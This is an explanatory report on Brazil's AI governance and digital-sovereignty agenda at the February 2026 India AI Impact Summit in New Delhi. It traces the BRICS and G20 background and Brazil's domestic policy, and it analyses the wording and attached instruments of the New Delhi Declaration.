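# Global South coalition-building and Brazil's agenda at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi

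## The summit and the terms of the dispute

The India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in a country of the Global South, the political grouping of developing and emerging countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the leaders' day by saying that AI must serve inclusion, "particularly for the Global South", as his office's news service reported (PMINDIA, 2026). On the same day, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for governments to make global rules on AI together, with the United Nations at the centre, according to *Lula Calls for UN-Led AI Governance to Prevent Tech Domination*. The summit ended with a short statement of principles, the New Delhi Declaration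 on AI Impact, which is not legally binding. Brazil endorsed it even though it does not mention the United Nations or limit the power of technology companies.

Why Brazil did so, and how much it lost, are disputed. The Brazilian journalist Tatiana Dias argued in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (2026) that the summit had abandoned Lula's agenda where it mattered most. Others had come to New Delhi hoping for a coalition of countries outside the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that many of them left disappointed by the lack of concrete progress. The AI declaration is only part of the evidence on either point, because in the same week Brazil and India signed bilateral agreements, and India joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement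 among selected countries on the security of AI and semiconductor supply chains.

### From safety to adoption

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was a closed event about the risks of AI for 29 governments and executives from a handful of companies. Safety was still the main theme at the second, in Seoul in 2024. The third, in Paris in February 2025, put more emphasis on investment and practical use. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Modi co-chaired it, and more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries. Fifty-eight countries signed the closing statement, including Brazil, China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. New Delhi followed a year later, and Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

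By 2026 the main theme had become adoption and development, meaning getting AI into clinics, schools, farms and government offices. The Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the change to much of the world wanting to share in AI and fearing exclusion by economic barriers or by systems that do not fit local needs. By this account, the new emphasis was a gain for developing countries. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* similarly describes the focus on development as a challenge to the narrow agendas of earlier summits, but it also reports experts' doubts that the New Delhi meeting could change the course of international governance.

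A less flattering explanation, which some policymakers gave Nolan, is that New Delhi simply continued a move from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* also treats the New Delhi summit as a continuation of the French one. The two explanations are compatible, because a health ministry that wants an AI service and a company that wants to sell one both favour adoption. They may still disagree about who should own the service and who should set its rules, and Brazil's agenda focused on that disagreement.

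### The week in New Delhi

The AI Now Institute (2026), a US research organisation critical of the large technology companies, noted that India presented the summit as an extension of its 2023 G20 presidency, which had strengthened its claim to be a bridge between the Global North and the Global South.

The summit was also an enormous public event. Some 300,000 people came, by Brookings' figure, and the exhibition alongside the conference had more than 300 pavilions. Organisers extended the exhibition to 21 February. Preparatory work ran through seven working groups, which India called "Chakras", under three headings called "Sutras": People, Planet and Progress. The groups covered these subjects:

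- economic growth and social good
- democratising AI resources, meaning wider access to the means of building and using AI
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- human capital, meaning skills and training
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, including the energy use of AI

More than 100 countries engaged through the groups, according to India's Press Information Bureau.

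Most of the high-level diplomacy fell on 19 February. The official programme, in PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026), began with an opening ceremony at which Modi, Macron, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and industry leaders were to speak. At the leaders' plenary at noon, heads of state, ministers and officials of international institutions were to set out their priorities on governance, infrastructure and cooperation. At the CEO roundtable at 5:30 p.m., company executives met government leaders to discuss investment, research, supply chains and AI deployment.

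The guest list leaned towards Europe for a summit with this purpose. India's foreign ministry named 20 visiting leaders in a press release from the High Commission of India, Colombo, *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Eleven were European and two were African, from the island states of Mauritius and Seychelles. Ministerial delegations from more than 45 countries were due to join them, so ministers and officials, rather than leaders, represented much of the developing world. One participant said in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* that Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

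Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended the summit. Bill Gates and Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, had been expected to speak, but Gates withdrew hours before a keynote address and Huang cancelled days ahead. Nvidia sent another executive, Jay Puri, to lead its delegation, according to Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026).

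### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to make its own decisions about the data, infrastructure, software and rules that its digital life depends on. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) traces the idea's rise in Brazil and the European Union to the years after 2016, when governments wanted to respond to their dependence on foreign technology and to platforms that circumvented their rules. This dependence is visible in Brazil's public sector, which spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years, according to a 2025 study that Dias cites. An administration that relies on one supplier's products for its daily work cannot easily switch when the price or the terms change.

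In a discussion that the Washington-based Inter-American Dialogue recorded in *AI in the Global South*, Beatriz Vasconcellos divided AI sovereignty for Brazil into four elements: data, operations, technology and governance. A country can have one without the others. In CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, gives the example of a cloud service whose servers are in a developing country but controlled by a large foreign company. The company can switch off the service from abroad even though the data stay in the country.

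American officials used "sovereignty" in another sense. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology", and offered American technology as a base for other countries to build on. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said sovereignty depended on access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". *Reframing Impact* criticizes the commercial use of the term, arguing that large companies have taken over the idea of sovereignty to sell it back to states.

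Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies take a position between these in a joint report. They argue that most countries cannot build every layer of AI themselves, from chips to applications, and recommend "managed interdependence". A government would map what it depends on, act where it can, spread its purchases among several suppliers and insist on common standards so that it can switch suppliers. A country that can switch can buy American systems and keep a good deal of freedom. But if only a few companies sell what it needs, and most answer to the same government, spreading its contracts gives less protection than it seems to.

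### Multilateral and multistakeholder governance

In multilateral governance, states make the rules as formal equals, usually through the United Nations. Uganda's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as that of the United States. Multistakeholder governance includes companies, civil society groups and technical bodies alongside states. Its best-known example is ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, where governments mainly advise. Lula asked for multilateral governance. The AI declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the phrase "multistakeholder engagement".

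Writing in CircleID, Görgen bases his case against the multistakeholder model on the history of ICANN, where he says companies gradually took control, civil society became decorative and states lost any active voice. He expects worse for AI, because participants without billions of dollars in computing power, data and talent cannot take part as equals. The New Delhi programme gives his argument some support. Apar Gupta, another writer for Tech Policy Press, objected that the summit gave multinational companies parity with sovereign governments, while civil society was outside the room where executives and leaders met. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* is less critical. It says New Delhi opened additional avenues for civil society, but that across the summit series, groups other than states and companies have had little power over agendas and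 outcomes.

Görgen's other precedent weakens the case for the UN. He warns that the AI summits may end like the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that he dates to 2003 and describes as decades of rhetorical stalemate with no redistribution of power. Formal equality among states there did not give the poorer ones more control over digital infrastructure. American opposition is another obstacle. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. A UN body could still help smaller countries agree on a common position, but it would have little power over American companies if the United States stayed out.

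### Binding and voluntary commitments

The summit produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which leading AI companies endorsed. The commitments are voluntary rather than binding, so they create no legal duty and depend on goodwill and reputation. According to Nolan, the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. Some of the subjects that Görgen found missing from the AI declaration would need binding rules. One example is the compulsory licensing of models, which would legally require their owners to let others use them.

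Voluntary language helped the host because more governments could accept it. The United States, which had refused the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi one, as did China. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to non-binding cooperation even while it opposes formal global institutions. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, called the existence of any company commitments "a good sign" and hoped that binding agreements would follow. But because the language was voluntary, the endorsements are weak evidence that Brazil's government had changed its mind about the UN or that the endorsing countries agree on much.

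The distinction between binding and non-binding agreements is separate from the one between multilateral and multistakeholder governance. Most UN General Assembly resolutions are multilateral and non-binding. Even if Brazil had won every reference to the United Nations that it wanted, the text could still have lacked any means of enforcement.

### What developing countries lack

The most measurable shortage is of compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves under a fifth for all other countries, including rich ones. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, counted 32 countries with data centres fit for advanced AI development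 and more than 150 with none. Africa and South America had almost no such centres.

The ownership of AI data centres is more concentrated than their location. According to the ITU, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A new data centre in São Paulo or Nairobi would therefore make their geographic distribution more even, but would not necessarily change who controls them.

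Cheap electricity does not solve the problem either. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 percent. Modest difficulties with regulation, finance or trust can cancel that margin. In this model, the main thing energy-rich developing countries lack is institutional credibility with foreign buyers: stable rules, enforceable data protection and dependable power contracts.

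Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). But only one in five generative AI job vacancies was in a middle-income country, a sign that their governments and companies have few specialists to draw on. Low-income countries have barely begun to adopt the technology. Language is another obstacle, because models learn from digital text and many languages have little of it. India's government-backed BharatGen project launched a model for 22 Indian languages at the summit, an effort that few smaller countries could pay for alone.

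All this weakens a government's bargaining position. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a single mid-sized country is a minor customer to any of them. But the choice of suppliers is growing. Dhanani (2026) found in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that China, India and the Gulf states were expanding what they offer to the Global South. India therefore appears to be a seller to the Global South as well as a spokesman for it, and its interests may differ from those of a country that only buys.

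### Main events of February 2026

Sources differ on the AI declaration's date and number of endorsers. The text is dated 19 February, but many delegates expected it on Friday the 20th, and it came out late on Saturday the 21st. India then announced 88 endorsers, which the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw broke down as 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). More endorsers joined afterwards.

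- **10 February:** Draft of the AI declaration.
- **14 February:** India names the 20 foreign leaders it expects.
- **16 February:** The summit begins and Modi opens the exhibition.
- **18 February:** Modi welcomes the visiting leaders.
- **19 February:** Opening ceremony, leaders' plenary and CEO roundtable; Lula speaks.
- **20 February:** India joins Pax Silica; the main summit ends.
- **21 February:** India announces the AI declaration with 88 endorsers; India and Brazil conclude bilateral agreements; the exhibition closes.
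- **After 21 February:** The count rises to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, and to 92 on the list of India's Ministry of External Affairs: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

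## Brazil's AI diplomacy before the summit, 2024 to January 2026

Brazil developed the position it brought to New Delhi while chairing the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025. It wanted governments to make the rules for AI through the United Nations, and it wanted developing countries to own more of the technology and keep more of the income from it. Its clearest result came from BRICS, a group of large emerging countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Indonesia. In July 2025 the group's leaders, including India's, endorsed a statement that placed the UN at the centre of AI governance. Brazil's record at home was weaker. Congress had not passed the country's AI bill, and public bodies were signing large contracts with American technology companies.

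### The G20 presidency of 2024

The G20 is a forum of the world's largest economies, including the United States. On 18 November 2024, Lula told its leaders that it was essential to build governance that would maximise AI's opportunities and reduce its risks, according to an opinion piece in the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato.

Brazil's presidency also led to the São Luís Declaration, a set of recommendations on the future of AI. The research and advocacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil contributed to it, as its co-director Rafael Zanatta recalled in a briefing before the New Delhi summit, *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026* (Zanatta 2025). One of the organisation's concerns was that people who label data and moderate content for AI companies often work through subcontractors and without psychological support.

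These gains were modest, since neither a speech nor a set of recommendations obliges governments to act. Brazil could go further at BRICS, where it did not need American consent.

### The BRICS statement of July 2025

The BRICS leaders endorsed their statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. It was the first of three documents planned for their summit (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*) and is separate from the BRICS declaration of September 2026. Lula told the meeting that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

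The guidelines BRICS published for non-military AI begin with a clause on the United Nations. The leaders called the UN "central" to global AI governance and said they must strengthen that governance through the UN system, with developing countries taking a meaningful part in decisions. They accepted "complementary roles" for regional and multistakeholder bodies and promised to work with companies, civil society and researchers, but they gave governments the "fundamental and leading role".

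The leaders supported the right of every country to regulate AI within its own jurisdiction, protect its data and foster "technological autonomy". This is hard to reconcile with their wish to avoid fragmented governance "at all costs", because each country's rules will differ. As a partial answer, the leaders called for interoperable standards, which are technical specifications that let systems built under different laws work together.

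They declared that all countries, whatever their level of development, have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI. They backed cooperation to ease access to AI technology and its "critical components" and to remove barriers to research finance, but did not name a supplier, a sum of money or a date.

In the data clause, the leaders mainly called for developing countries to have fair and secure access to good data, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. Brazil's complaint that foreign companies take data out of a country appears more clearly in the intellectual property clause. There the leaders called for protection against unauthorised use of copyrighted work by AI, to prevent "exploitative data extraction", and for fair payment to rights holders.

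The leaders also agreed on these points:

- fair and transparent market regulation that encourages competition, with no company named and no limit on size
- open-source development, in line with national policies
- technical standards that do not shut out small companies and developing economies
- digital public infrastructure, meaning shared state-backed systems such as India's identity and payment systems, as a possible route to wider inclusion
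- protection for workers, and less environmental damage from AI itself
- independent audits to find and reduce discriminatory bias
- caution about artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, which could create new dependence if a few actors controlled it

India accepted all of this. The leaders' general declaration from the same summit, published on PMINDIA, stressed the importance of adopting the AI statement. Seven months before it hosted the AI summit, India had thus agreed that the UN should be central, that governments should lead and that each country may write its own rules. It had also agreed to help put two UN initiatives into operation, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel on AI.

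Near the end of the text, the leaders said they would promote their shared approaches "across relevant international fora", which plainly include an AI summit. This was the undertaking Brazil could most easily hold India to, but it was weak. It created no legal duty, and a host can promote a position without insisting on it when other governments object. India had also not accepted any specific restraint on the large technology companies, such as a limit on their size or compulsory licensing of their models.

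### The economic argument for sovereignty

Brazil's case for digital sovereignty is partly economic. When people and public bodies in Brazil use a foreign company's service, they produce data that the company stores and processes on systems it controls, often abroad. The profits, skilled jobs and technical knowledge build up where the company does its research. Brazil pays for the finished service, and the longer an office uses that service, the more it costs to switch suppliers.

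*Contratos, Códigos e Controle* (Silva, Rocha and colleagues 2025) compares this to renting a home, arguing that the state pays month after month for systems it neither owns nor controls. Its researchers, from the University of São Paulo, the University of Brasília and the Fundação Getulio Vargas, searched two official procurement databases for 113 terms linked to technology companies, resellers and products. After removing duplicates, they found that public bodies had committed at least R$23 billion (about $4.2 billion) to foreign software, cloud services and security tools between 2014 and mid-2025. A separate government price database showed R$10.4 billion in the year to June 2025.

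Dias's figure of more than $200 million for Google products is somewhat higher than the study's own numbers support. Silva and colleagues found R$938.8 million in Google contracts on the national procurement portal between 2022 and June 2025. That is about $171 million at the exchange rate used in *Brazil is Learning Achieving Tech Sovereignty is Easier Said Than Done* (Martins, 2025). Adding Google contracts for the same years from the other database brings the total to about $190 million, though some contracts may appear in both.

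About 87% of the R$938.8 million dates from the first half of 2025. The totals are the values of contracts, which may run for years, so public bodies have committed this money but may not have spent it all. Microsoft was a larger supplier than Google, whose chief executive Lula met in New Delhi. One database lists R$3.27 billion in contracts for Microsoft products since 2014, about half of it from the first six months of 2025.

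These numbers are good evidence of dependence, but weaker evidence of loss. Silva and colleagues calculate that R$23 billion would have paid for 86 data centres, but a data centre does not replace an office program or a database, and the comparison leaves out the value of the work public employees did with the software. Unlike timber or ore, data can be copied, so a country that sends data abroad can keep the original, though it may lack the means to turn the data into a product.

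The argument is more convincing about the future. If public bodies buy from foreign companies, Brazilian companies have less chance to develop alternatives, and the next government faces the same short list of suppliers. Brazil has tried to avoid this before. Large parts of the federal administration ran for years on free software such as Linux, after a movement that began in Lula's first term. According to Martins, the government started contracting with Microsoft in 2016, under President Michel Temer, and the dependence has deepened since. Silva and colleagues see a longer trend and do not blame any single government.

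### Policy at home

Brazil has a national AI plan for 2024 to 2028, and a doctoral thesis by Cassino (2025) sets out its planned investments. Public funding for AI includes R$667 million to support the AI value chain and a R$400 million fund for start-ups, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. Developers in Brazil have trained SoberanIA, a Portuguese-language model, on local infrastructure. Public bodies could run it on their own machines and use it in schools, health services and environmental monitoring. A model like this addresses one layer of the dependence that Silva and colleagues describe, but the chips it runs on would still come from abroad.

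The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would regulate AI systems according to the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 proposed amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). An opinion piece in Brasil de Fato from late November 2024 charged that Lula's government had first pushed for stronger protections and then helped to dismantle the proposal, days after his speech at the G20.

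The bill then slowed down in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings between May and September 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, while the deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). A Chamber committee did approve a narrower bill that month on the rights of AI consumers, including human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

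By July, Congress had postponed the main vote on the AI bill until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias's *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Lula was asking other governments for AI rules that Brazil had not managed to pass itself. This made Brazil a less persuasive example, but it does not defeat the argument for international rules, because a government that struggles to regulate foreign companies alone has more reason to want help.

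The government has made more progress on competition. In a study, the finance ministry (Ministério da Fazenda) proposed updating competition law for digital platforms, and the government sent Congress a digital markets bill, PL 4675/25. The Chamber passed it on 3 December 2026, and it now goes to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The bill would create a unit inside CADE, the competition authority, to examine very large digital companies. The revenue thresholds are R$50 billion worldwide and R$5 billion in Brazil, so Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft could all qualify.

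The unit would consider a company's market power, its control over data and other businesses' dependence on it, since high revenue alone would not be enough. CADE's tribunal would then decide whether to name the company as systemically relevant and impose special obligations. CADE can already act case by case. In December 2025, it reached a settlement with Google over exclusivity in contracts with makers of Android phones and mobile operators (CADE, 2025). The new bill would let it set obligations in advance, which is closer to the limits on big tech that Lula has called for than anything the BRICS leaders accepted.

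### Data centres and who benefits

In 2025 the government also offered tax benefits to companies that build data centres, under a measure called ReData. Companies that take the benefits must invest the equivalent of 2% of their equipment spending in projects that develop Brazil's digital industry. They must also reserve 10% of their computing capacity for the domestic market, or less in the north and north-east, but could use the rest to serve customers abroad.

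Whether foreign investment in data centres contradicts the sovereignty argument depends on what sovereignty requires. Such investment is the quickest way for a country with little compute to get more. A data centre on Brazilian soil is subject to Brazilian courts and regulators, and can serve Brazilian universities and companies. This fits the idea of managed interdependence.

But storing data in Brazil does not give the country control over it. Martins points to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that can require American companies to hand over data in response to a legal demand, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft official told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that no request since 2020 had led it to disclose to the US government any business or government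 content stored outside the United States, but the law can still require it to do so.

The government's main answer on data centres is the conditions themselves, which direct some private investment towards Brazilian industry. André Fernandes, director of a technology law institute in Recife, told Martins that this was far too little for a state that meant to plan its technological development. He also objected to the lighter duties in the north and north-east. Those regions are attractive to investors because they have more renewable energy and good submarine cable links, but they also have the least digital capacity. The terms therefore look too weak to support the sovereignty argument, even though seeking foreign investment is compatible with it in principle.

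The government has a similar problem with its own data. Its "sovereign cloud" runs software from Brazilian public companies on hardware from large technology companies, including Microsoft. In October 2025 the president's security office, GSI, prepared a cooperation agreement with AWS and issued new rules on storing classified data in private clouds. After criticism, the office replied that the rules do not let public cloud companies such as AWS host classified information. It said the agreement covers workshops and simulation exercises, involves no hosting of government data and guarantees no future contracts. This reply addresses the most alarming reading of the agreement, but not researcher André Ramiro's wider point that Brazil turns to these companies because no alternative has infrastructure close to theirs.

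Congress may decide on incentives for data-centre investment before it decides on AI rules. Ribeiro, who is in charge of the AI bill, asked in June 2026 for a separate bill on the incentives to be given priority and ruled out adding them to the AI bill, as Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*.

Rafael Grohmann, a media scholar at the University of Toronto, has a more basic objection. In *Sovereignty* (Grohmann 2026), an interview published before the summit, he argues that the usual debate sets states against big tech and leaves out who holds power and who benefits inside a country. He finds the same fault in the word "governance", because it suggests that workers, companies and governments have an equal voice. On this view, transferring control from an American company to the Brazilian state or a Brazilian company could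 leave most Brazilians no better off.

Grohmann's alternative is "popular digital sovereignty", in which communities control technology themselves, sometimes with the state and sometimes against it. The main example is the technology group of Brazil's Homeless Workers Movement, which teaches programming in poor suburbs and runs a service through which people can hire the movement's members as builders and domestic workers. Grohmann calls such projects prototypes and accepts that they are struggling to survive. They could not supply the compute that a ministry needs. The criticism is still useful for judging policies like ReData by who gets the computing capacity, jobs and electricity, as well as who owns the data centres.

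### India as a partner

India seemed the obvious partner for Brazil. It had endorsed the BRICS statement and would chair the group in 2026. Zanatta observed in December 2025 that India also presented itself as a spokesman for developing countries on unequal technological capacity, dependence on foreign infrastructure and digital sovereignty.

India also had practical appeal. Zanatta credits it with a strong influence in Brazil on digital public infrastructure, in which the state keeps control of a shared base and private companies build services on top. This arrangement offers a partial way out of the renting problem that Silva and colleagues describe. But the shared interest in building public systems did not mean that India wanted to confront the American companies.

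Brazilian civil society groups were hopeful about the summit's subject but doubted that they would be heard. Zanatta thought a summit in the Global South might develop a language for AI regulation that differed from the Global North's and paid more attention to social needs and to states with limited capacity. The summit might also build on the São Luís Declaration and on Brazil's position in the BRICS statement. At a preparatory meeting in Bengaluru in autumn 2025, civil society groups from several countries discussed digital monopolies, shared public infrastructure and investment in public universities.

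Data Privacy Brasil wanted the summit to define AI safety more broadly. It argued that a system is not safe if producing it harms the workers who label data and moderate content. It also wanted safety to include protecting elections and public debate from large volumes of synthetic content.

Zanatta expected civil society participation to be very limited, because the AI summits had no formal procedure for including civil society and the host could largely decide how to run them. Visas and travel costs were further obstacles. The Global South Alliance, a network of 26 organisations, hoped its Indian members could reach the officials drafting the summit's texts. Zanatta advised groups to send governments proposed wording in advance, then compare successive versions to see what the drafters had kept, weakened or ignored.

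## The New Delhi Declaration, from the draft of 10 February to the final text

Zanatta had advised civil society groups to compare successive versions of the summit's texts. For the AI declaration, outsiders can do this only for the last stage of drafting. The earliest public version appears to be the "revised" draft that officials sent to the member states' telecommunications experts on 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's working paper *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later the Council sent out the same draft, with the same spelling mistakes, in *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

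The adopted text, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, differs from the draft in these ways:

- "In complimentarily with" became "In complementarity with".
- "We will work to fostering" became "we will work to foster".
- "Centered" became "centred".
- The paragraph on science gained a comma.
- A blank for the number of countries disappeared from the preamble.
- The list of endorsers got a new heading, and real names replaced the placeholders A, B and C.

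The substance of the AI declaration therefore did not change after 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. Neither Lula's speech on 19 February nor anyone else's affected the wording. A government that disliked the text could refuse it, endorse it anyway, or try to reopen a document that others were already approving. The EU's ambassadors had the declaration on the agenda for their 18 February meeting, according to the Austrian Parliament's register entry *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

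India published the declaration late, probably because the organisers were using the extra day to collect signatures rather than to negotiate the text, since the wording stayed the same as in the draft. On Friday 20 February the minister, Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 signatories had joined and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

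### What the draft cannot show

The word "revised" implies at least one earlier version, but none appears to be public. The most specific account of the negotiations is *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group. It reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations, and that "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's address, is missing from the final text. DGA Group thinks outside pressure softened some provisions, but does not name the government responsible.

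The headings of the declaration support this account. India had set up working groups on "safe and trusted AI" and "inclusion for social empowerment". The matching parts of the declaration are titled "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment", and the words "safety", "inclusion" and "inclusive" appear nowhere. Both titles were already in the draft of 10 February. References to AI safety had also declined over the earlier summits. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counted 15 in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's and six in the Paris statement.

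The United States is the most likely source of the pressure. It had refused to sign the Paris "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", and the New Delhi text contains neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable". This evidence is circumstantial, since no published document shows an American request.

Brazil's requests are just as unclear. Its negotiators may have proposed wording on the United Nations and lost, or may never have formally proposed it. Görgen and Dias both report that Lula was reluctant to endorse the text, but neither describes a Brazilian amendment.

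### The seven pillars

The declaration has fewer than 1,000 words. After a preamble, it covers the subjects of the seven working groups one by one. Under each heading, the endorsers state a shared aim and then mention one or more separate documents or platforms.

| Pillar | What the endorsers state | Attached instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to AI resources is important if all countries are to develop and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
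| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption can drive development; open-source AI can help "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks are important | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
| Science | Removing structural barriers to research infrastructure can promote the use of AI in science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
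| Access for social empowerment | AI can give people access to knowledge and services, and collaboration helps | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | People need AI skills, and officials need training | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources makes efficient systems important | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

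The endorsers "take note of" most of these instruments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that they exist without approving them. They use slightly warmer language for the Trusted AI Commons, whose development they "recognize", and for the principles on efficiency, which they recognize "would guide us".

A country therefore did not join any of the attached instruments by endorsing the AI declaration. Several of these had their own, much shorter lists of supporters. According to DGA Group, the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the other texts because it thought they duplicated existing UN mechanisms. The UN thus had some support in the negotiations, even though the declaration does not mention it.

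### The attached instruments and their use

The Trusted AI Commons is meant to be a shared collection of tools for checking AI systems. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, lists its planned contents as evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for auditing systems and reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and contributors would volunteer. In CPPR's example, a government such as Nigeria's or Tanzania's could use the tools to test an AI system for fairness before buying it. This would help ministries that have no specialists of their own.

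By February 2026, UNICEF and twenty-two countries had endorsed the Commons, including Brazil, Nigeria, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The Commons had not yet opened to the public when DGA Group wrote about it shortly after the summit. Later sources describe only plans. *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026) lists a contribution to the Commons among the activities of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD.

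The Global AI Impact Commons opened at the summit. It is a public collection of AI projects already in use in fields such as farming, health and education. Each entry follows a standard format that sets out the results, the partners, and the money, staff and technology the project needed, so that officials in other countries can judge whether the project could work there. One entry, on the Indian courtroom system Adalat AI, attributes the system's success partly to modest resource requirements and a common-law tradition, which many African countries share. Adalat AI is now running pilots in Africa, but Singh and colleagues do not say that the Commons led to them.

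The Carnegie India essays warn that the Commons could become unreliable without constant maintenance, a permanent institution behind it and stable funding. They also suggest adding projects that failed. People using the collection to decide what to buy need those examples, because a list of successes cannot show how often similar projects go wrong. Carnegie India helped create the Commons, so its warnings are more persuasive than its praise.

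The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI relates most directly to the shortages of compute and skills in developing countries. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights organisation, says the Charter gives useful guidance on under-represented languages, open and interoperable standards, and training, but objects that its first goal, building AI capacity, leaves out the effects on the environment, workers and human rights. CPPR counts 22 signatories to the Charter, while Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations.

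Twenty-four countries endorsed the principles on reskilling. Another 20 countries and UNICEF endorsed an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, a side document whose title includes the word "inclusion", which had been dropped from the main declaration. IndiaAI, India's official AI programme, has published the Charter, the framework for the Trusted AI Commons and other texts on its *Key Outcomes* page.

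Most of the instruments therefore exist as documents, and at least one is a working website, but there is much less evidence that anyone uses them. Neither DGA Group nor Singh and colleagues identify a government that has bought, tested or changed an AI system because of any of them, though both wrote within three months of the summit.

### What the text leaves out

The AI declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, "non-binding" three times, "multistakeholder" twice and "national sovereignty" once. It never mentions the United Nations, multilateralism, the Global South or developing countries, and it doesn't contain the words "governance", "risk" or "rights". Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* pointed out that "power" appears only as part of the word "empowerment".

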